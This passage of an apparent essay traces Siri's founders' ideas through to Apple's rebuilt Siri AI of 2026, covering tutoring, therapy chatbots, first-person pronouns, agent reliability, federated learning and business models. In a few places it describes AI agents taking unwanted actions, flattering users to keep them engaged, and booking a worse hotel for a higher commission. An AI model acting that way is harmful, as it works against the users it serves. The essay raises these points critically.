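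Gruber had described the opportunities in more detail in Amsterdam, including AI tutors that can detect what a learner is missing and adjust the lesson. He said that a personal tutor improves a child's performance by one standard deviation on average, and by two if the child is struggling. A gain of one standard deviation would lift a typical pupil above about 84 percent of the others. These figures are optimistic even for human tutors. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan's review of randomised trials, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift the same pupil above about 64 percent. This would still be a large benefit if software could deliver it cheaply to every child.

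On mental health, Gruber argued that techniques such as cognitive behavioural therapy work through conversation and that there are not enough psychiatrists. A trial published the following year supports his argument. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among depressed users of the chatbot. A waiting list is a lenient comparison because people on it do not expect to improve, and Therabot, unlike a general chatbot, was a specialised system under clinical supervision.

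Therabot's users also rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. This complicates Gruber's call for "clear boundaries", because some attachment may be part of how such a chatbot helps.

People become attached to general-purpose chatbots that have no clinical purpose. IBM describes users mourning a GPT-4 model in deeply personal terms after OpenAI retired it. Hindi (2025) reports in *Robert* that Lionel Robert, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, called dependence problematic but "good for business". Affection is an effective way to keep people coming back, which is the business incentive Gruber had criticised in social media.

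The evidence that chatbots make people lonely is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

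Both voices initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence. The benefit shrank among heavy users, and it shrank most with the neutral voice. This gives some reason to doubt that a more machine-like manner protects people.

### Should an assistant say "I"?

Gruber's example of a clear boundary was a rule that AI should not call itself "I" or "me", because the words subtly change how people perceive the relationship. Gary Bolles, who writes about the future of work, likewise regards a chat interface that refers to itself with human pronouns as a deliberate attempt to hack the human mind. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea" in a New York Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025). When ChatGPT apologised in 2023 for being unable to help with a request, Shneiderman proposed replacing the apology with a statement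 that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. This wording is an improvement because it identifies who made the decision.

KMWorld's *What are your chatbot's pronouns?* argues that a chatbot would sound awkward calling itself "it". A chatbot that said "It apologizes for its error" would sound ridiculous. But a chatbot can avoid using pronouns for itself by stating that the last answer was wrong and giving the right one.

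Apple had tried something similar for decades. In *How Siri Makes Computers (and Coders) More Human*, published in Scientific American in January 2012, the technology columnist David Pogue pointed out that before Siri the company's software had always avoided "I" and "you", which led to messages such as "The document could not be opened because it could not be found." Such messages are clumsy and, unlike Shneiderman's, leave out who or what is responsible.

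*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested almost exactly what Gruber proposed. In the experiment, 2,165 Americans used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". They rated the "I" version as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a spoken voice to the text had a broader effect, making the chatbot seem more human and more accurate. Gruber is probably right that the pronoun matters, but it matters less than the voice, which Siri has had since Apple launched it on the iPhone.

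### Siri's personality

Siri broke Apple's rule about pronouns. In one of Pogue's examples, it answered "I love you" with "That's sweet, David. Now can we get back to work?" When a user asked it to open the pod bay doors, a line from the film *2001*, it apologised in the words of the film's computer and then asked whether the user was happy now.

Apple was not solely responsible for this. Norman Winarsky recalled that the original team often discussed whether Siri should be gender neutral or have an "attitude". According to MacRumors' *How Apple Approached Developing Siri's Personality* (2011), he said that the version before the sale had "occasionally a light attitude". Someone who worked on Siri at Apple described the later personality as "friendly and humble", with an edge. A professional assistant says "I", and Gruber told Business Age that the team settled questions of tone, including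 how to answer abusive users, by asking what such an assistant would do.

Gruber did not mention Siri when he proposed the rule. He came closest to addressing the tension at a June 2025 webinar for the marketing software company Demandbase. Cameron (2025), in *Navigating AI in 2025*, reports him saying that the team deliberately gave Siri no face or human-like persona so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. Siri did have no face, unlike the bow-tied assistant in Apple's Knowledge Navigator video. But it had a name, used "I" and made jokes, so it is hard to accept that it had no human-like persona.

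Gruber's position has a reasonable defence. The original Siri's conversations lasted only a few turns, and people had written its replies. A joke told while someone sets an alarm is unlikely to make them dependent. A language model can talk for hours about a user's divorce, so a convention that was harmless in 2011 may be harmful now. But Siri's pattern for conversational AI included the pronoun, and Gruber said in Amsterdam that he was proud Siri had set that pattern and that "everyone copied it".

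His advice on working with AI is also in tension with the rule. He recommends treating chatbots as a team and giving them roles, and at the Demandbase webinar he suggested roles including professor and therapist. People who follow this advice will naturally think of the software as something like a colleague.

There are reasons beyond charm to give an assistant a character. Pogue argued that writing in the first person had made messages clearer by forcing engineers to think like the people using their machines. This argument has lost some force now that models generate most of their own sentences. A stronger one is that a consistent character can include limits. In June 2026 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the company had designed its new Siri to refuse romantic relationships, and criticised other chatbots for flattering users to keep them engaged. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig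 Federighi* (2026) quotes his version of Siri's answer to such users: "that's not what I'm here for". Siri would be setting the kind of boundary Gruber wants while speaking in the first person, though the refusal probably matters more to a lonely user than the pronoun does.

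## Whether language models have delivered an assistant that acts, 2024–2026

An assistant that books a trip or pays a bill has to do more than converse well. Gruber saw the main difficulty as systems integration, making separately built parts work together. Siri's three founders gave the Computer History Museum an interview in 2013 on condition that it stay private until they agreed to release it, which took more than a decade. Weber's article on the interview includes a clip, apparently from the same recording, captioned as Gruber explaining how agentic AI is like assembling a 747. "Agentic" is the museum's word, which Weber describes as newish.

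The comparison presumably means that good engines and wings do not make an aircraft until somebody has joined them and tested the whole. In Weber's example, an assistant handling a takeaway order finds a highly rated Thai restaurant but does not check the journey time with a mapping service, so the food arrives too late. He argues that language models have made some of the components much smarter and more fluent, but have only begun to solve how to coordinate them. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, reviews decades of promised assistants, including Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana, and complains that they could manage a demo or two before breaking "at basically every other seam".

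Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the pattern. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a task has eight steps, the same as the number of services behind Gruber's restaurant search in 2010, and that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then:

*at 95 percent per step: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent*

*at 99 percent per step: 0.99⁸ ≈ 92 percent*

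An assistant that completes each step correctly 19 times out of 20 would therefore fail on about a third of such tasks. To fail on only one in a hundred, it would need to complete each step correctly nearly 99.9 percent of the time.

Real agents can do better than this because they can try again. If the 95 percent assistant noticed every failure and had one more attempt at the step, with the same chance of success, it would complete about 98 percent of its tasks. Language models have an advantage here over the first Siri, which followed sequences its engineers had laid out in advance, because a model can read an error message and look for another route. But a second attempt doesn't help if the agent has booked a table for the wrong Friday and not noticed, or has already sent an embarrassing message.

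### The talking chimpanzee

In 2024 Gruber worried that people would put language models in charge of things because the models spoke well. According to IDEO U's AI-assisted summary of his appearance on its Creative Confidence Podcast, *Humanistic AI*, he warned against giving them control of complex operations such as financial services or programming environments, because their developers had not trained them for such work. He compared them to a talking chimpanzee, which might seem intelligent but should not fly an aeroplane.

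The comparison is a good argument against judging competence by fluency, but the claim about training was weaker, at least for programming. Language models had already learned from a lot of code by 2024, and developers have since trained them directly on programming tasks, where a computer can run the code and score it.

Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* reports that by June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were promoting agents that could write code, search complicated sets of files, use apps and handle office tasks. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple's own developers were using such tools for coding, so programming now looks like a poor example for Gruber's warning.

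An agent's success at programming is weaker evidence that it can run errands. An agent can test code by running it, but no program can confirm that a hotel will suit someone's mother. It can also correct the code and try again, whereas if it books the wrong flight, the user may already have lost the fare.

Agents can also take actions they shouldn't, such as sending a message to the wrong person or paying a bill twice. Federighi said that people experimenting with agents were using Apple hardware to run them in more controlled environments.

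This danger differs from the one in Gruber's comparison because an agent, unlike a chimpanzee in a cockpit, may have the skill to carry out a step that it should not take. Gruber's advice to limit what models control has therefore held up better than his reason for it. The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval, as Siri did in 2010 when Gruber had to confirm his reservation with a click. That works for one booking, but an agent that works for many hours may take hundreds of actions, and a user who has to approve them all may save little effort by delegating the job.

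### The rebuilt Siri

Apple announced a more capable, personal Siri in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and introduced a completely rebuilt version, called Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. The company released it on 14 September with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system.

Apple (2026) describes an assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen and look things up on the web. It can find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also draft an email, edit and share photos, or add a recipe to the Notes app. When it writes to someone, it can imitate the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with them.

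The design partly resembles the service orchestration of 2010. A component Apple calls the system orchestrator uses an index of the user's content and a toolbox of app functions, both kept on the device. Language models now interpret requests, a capability that Siri's engineers once had to build by hand for each subject. Some models run on the device, and larger ones on Apple's servers.

Apple's announcement did not mention Google, whose Gemini models are an important part of the product. Axios reports that Apple built the new Siri through a partnership with Google, and Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* says that Apple's latest models use Gemini. At launch, Siri AI worked only in English and on recent devices, and Apple did not release it in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

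Its ability to find things has impressed reviewers most. Gizmodo tried the test version in July and got the correct flight times without searching an inbox. David Pogue, the columnist who wrote about the first Siri's manners in 2012, ran 125 tests on the finished version. He then published a log of a busy day, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), in which he says he has largely stopped opening apps. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agrees that it is "not perfect, but it's quite good". His main difficulty was remembering to use it, because he had learned not to bother with the old Siri.

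Actions have been less dependable. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked Siri to rotate a photo, which is on Apple's list of supported actions, it opened the cropping tool and said the user could do the rotating. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, based on the June test version, found that it could act only in Apple's own apps and was much less capable than Gemini. Apple had until September to fix such faults, but still called the product a beta at launch. In November, *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) still reported inconsistent behaviour.

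The most useful assessment is by Viticci (2026), who already relied on agents. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, he considers Siri's underlying models "subpar" and would not replace ChatGPT with Siri for anything beyond simple questions. But he thinks Siri has advantages no competitor can match, because it is part of the phone, knows a lot about its owner and can work inside the owner's apps. This is very close to Gruber's view of integration. A weaker model can be more helpful than a much stronger one if only the weaker model has access to the right message.

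The new Siri falls short as a do engine, though, because it is much better at drawing on information about its users than at acting for them. The small company's 2010 app had little information about its users, but it could buy a ticket, reserve a table and call a taxi. Most of the successes that reviewers describe in 2026 involve finding information, and Axios likewise describes Apple's AI as focused on gathering it. There are exceptions. Pogue photographed a restaurant bill, tapped the dishes each friend had eaten and let the phone work out what everyone owed, which Americans can pay through Apple's payment service.

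In *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, Siegler (2026) describes an Apple preview that lets developers connect their apps fully to Siri, so that people can use an app's functions without opening it. He thinks this could be Apple's most consequential announcement of the autumn. Agents that carry out long tasks are further off. Federighi told reporters in June that it was "very early days" for them. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, reports that Apple is developing one, but thinks the company's slow release cycle could leave it behind.

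Competitors are also trying to make assistants take the initiative. Siegler argues in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) that this could help them succeed where older assistants failed, because people faced with an empty text box often don't know what to ask for. Siri's founders also wanted an assistant that took the initiative, and planned one that would rebook a cancelled flight.

### What Siri's other founders think

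Kittlaus and Cheyer both expect Apple to get closer to their original idea. They spoke to CNN for a September 2026 article, which the Utah news site KSL ran as *They created Siri before Apple bought it*. They think Apple's App Store, its huge number of devices and its emphasis on privacy could give the new assistant an edge. Kittlaus attributed Apple's late start in AI to its habit of focusing on the next product launch. Gruber stayed at Apple much longer than either of them, but the article mentions him only as a co-founder, and he seems to have made no public comment on the new Siri.

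Cheyer has said the most about what language models changed. At a San Francisco event in May 2025, which Freethink's *Siri co-founder* transcribes, he explained that understanding words had once seemed hard but manageable. He said that in "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston", "Book" and "Star" are also the names of American cities, and there are 13 Bostons in the country. But he had no idea how to provide common sense, such as knowing what a restaurant is and what steps a reservation involves. Researchers had spent decades trying to type that knowledge in. Then developers trained models to predict the next word, and, he said, "the holy grail of common-sense reasoning just… fell out".

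That judgment is Cheyer's, not that of Gruber, who was still describing generative AI as a language savant in 2024. But Cheyer identifies a real change in what it takes to build an assistant. A language model can usually suggest sensible steps for a task that nobody prepared it for.

Suggesting the steps is still only part of the job. On an episode of a Masters of Scale podcast, apparently from 2026, Cheyer said that language models seem to know everything but "can't do much at all". His example was asking Siri to tell his wife that he would be late. Siri sends the message, he said, and ChatGPT does not. This is a weak example, because it mainly shows which company controls the phone. His general claim is also too strong for a year in which agents were writing code and using apps. And when he calls the original Siri and Viv more agentic than any current system, he is praising his own work.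 (He and Kittlaus started Viv Labs without Gruber in 2012 and later sold it to Samsung.)

His distinction between knowing and doing is more convincing. A model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but it needs live data from the airline to check whether tonight's flight has any seats left. To buy one, it also needs proof of the user's identity and permission to spend money. Cheyer also thinks chat is the wrong interface for many decisions. People choosing a holiday want to look at photographs and compare options, perhaps with somebody else.

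### Training on private data

An assistant that does more for people has to know more about them. Gruber insisted in 2017 that an AI with a personal memory must be private, and he later joined Sherpa.ai, a company working on part of that problem. *Forging Humanistic AI*, an undated podcast page from UX Magazine, introduces him as the company's chief AI strategy officer and describes his work there on training generative models by federated learning. He therefore had a commercial interest in the method as well as a long-standing concern for privacy.

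Ordinary training gathers everyone's data in one place. Federated learning sends the model to the data instead. In the standard version, a central server gives each participant, such as a hospital or a phone, a copy of the same model. Each participant trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changed settings. The server averages these, giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the improved model for another round. If a hospital has 3,000 records and a clinic has 1,000, then for each setting in the model:

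*new value = ¾ × hospital's value + ¼ × clinic's value*

The hospital and the clinic each benefit from what the other has learned without handing over their patients' records. This sensibly addresses a worry Gruber raised before ChatGPT, when he foresaw disputes over models trained on health data. The protection is incomplete, because researchers have reconstructed some training examples from the settings that participants send back. Developers can add random noise or combine the updates in encrypted form, but noise tends to make the model less accurate.

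Federated learning also protects data only during training, which leaves much of an assistant's privacy problem unsolved. An assistant that reads a user's email to find a flight needs private data to answer the request, and that data must go wherever the model runs. Apple does as much as it can on the device and sends harder requests to its Private Cloud Compute system. Apple says that the system does not store the data or let anyone see it, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. According to KSL, Apple sends only the data relevant to the task and has extended the system to Google's data centres.

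Even that cannot keep everything private once the assistant acts. A hotel needs a guest's name, dates and payment, whichever computer chose the hotel. A useful assistant therefore has to judge what each business needs to know. Because it will sometimes judge wrongly, its developers should use software that the model cannot change to enforce some limits on what it shares.

### Who pays for the assistant

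Siri's founders planned to make money from commissions, and Weber thinks the business model for such assistants is still unsettled. To see why commissions are attractive, suppose a hotel pays 10 percent on a $200 booking, which earns the assistant $20. If one in 50 people who click on an advertisement books a room, the hotel can pay only 40 cents a click for the same cost per booking, so a website needs 50 clicks to earn what the assistant earns from one reservation.

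Commission is also better for the user in one respect. Gruber complained that advertising rewarded social media companies for holding people's attention. A company paid by commission earns nothing until its assistant has arranged something, so it has no financial reason to keep the conversation going.

An assistant that earns commissions has a reason to arrange the wrong thing. Suppose the most suitable hotel costs $150 and pays 10 percent, while a slightly worse one costs $160 and pays 20 percent. The assistant makes $15 from the first and $32 from the second. The Siri of 2010 offered some protection against this by leaving the choice to the user. An agent that compares the hotels and books one by itself removes that protection, and the user may never learn what the alternatives were. Disclosing the commission would help, but requiring the assistant to ignore it when ranking the options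 would help more.

The businesses an assistant deals with also have to agree. Cheyer dislikes agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, partly because a travel company would lose its advertising income and its direct contact with customers. He argues that the interface, transactions and payments have to be designed together, so that companies have a reason to take part. Siegler (2026), in *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem*, warns that some developers may refuse to work with the new Siri because of their poor relations with Apple. A better language model cannot solve that problem. Agreements with Siri's partners were already slow to negotiate in 2011, and a company that fears losing its customers to an assistant has even less reason to sign one.

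Apple can wait for partners because it makes money by selling devices. It therefore has less need to advertise to Siri's users, but it also has an incentive to favour its own apps and keep people on its hardware. A subscription would tie an assistant's income more closely to whether its user is satisfied. However, some people could not afford the best assistants, and a company that charged a subscription could still take commissions from hotels.
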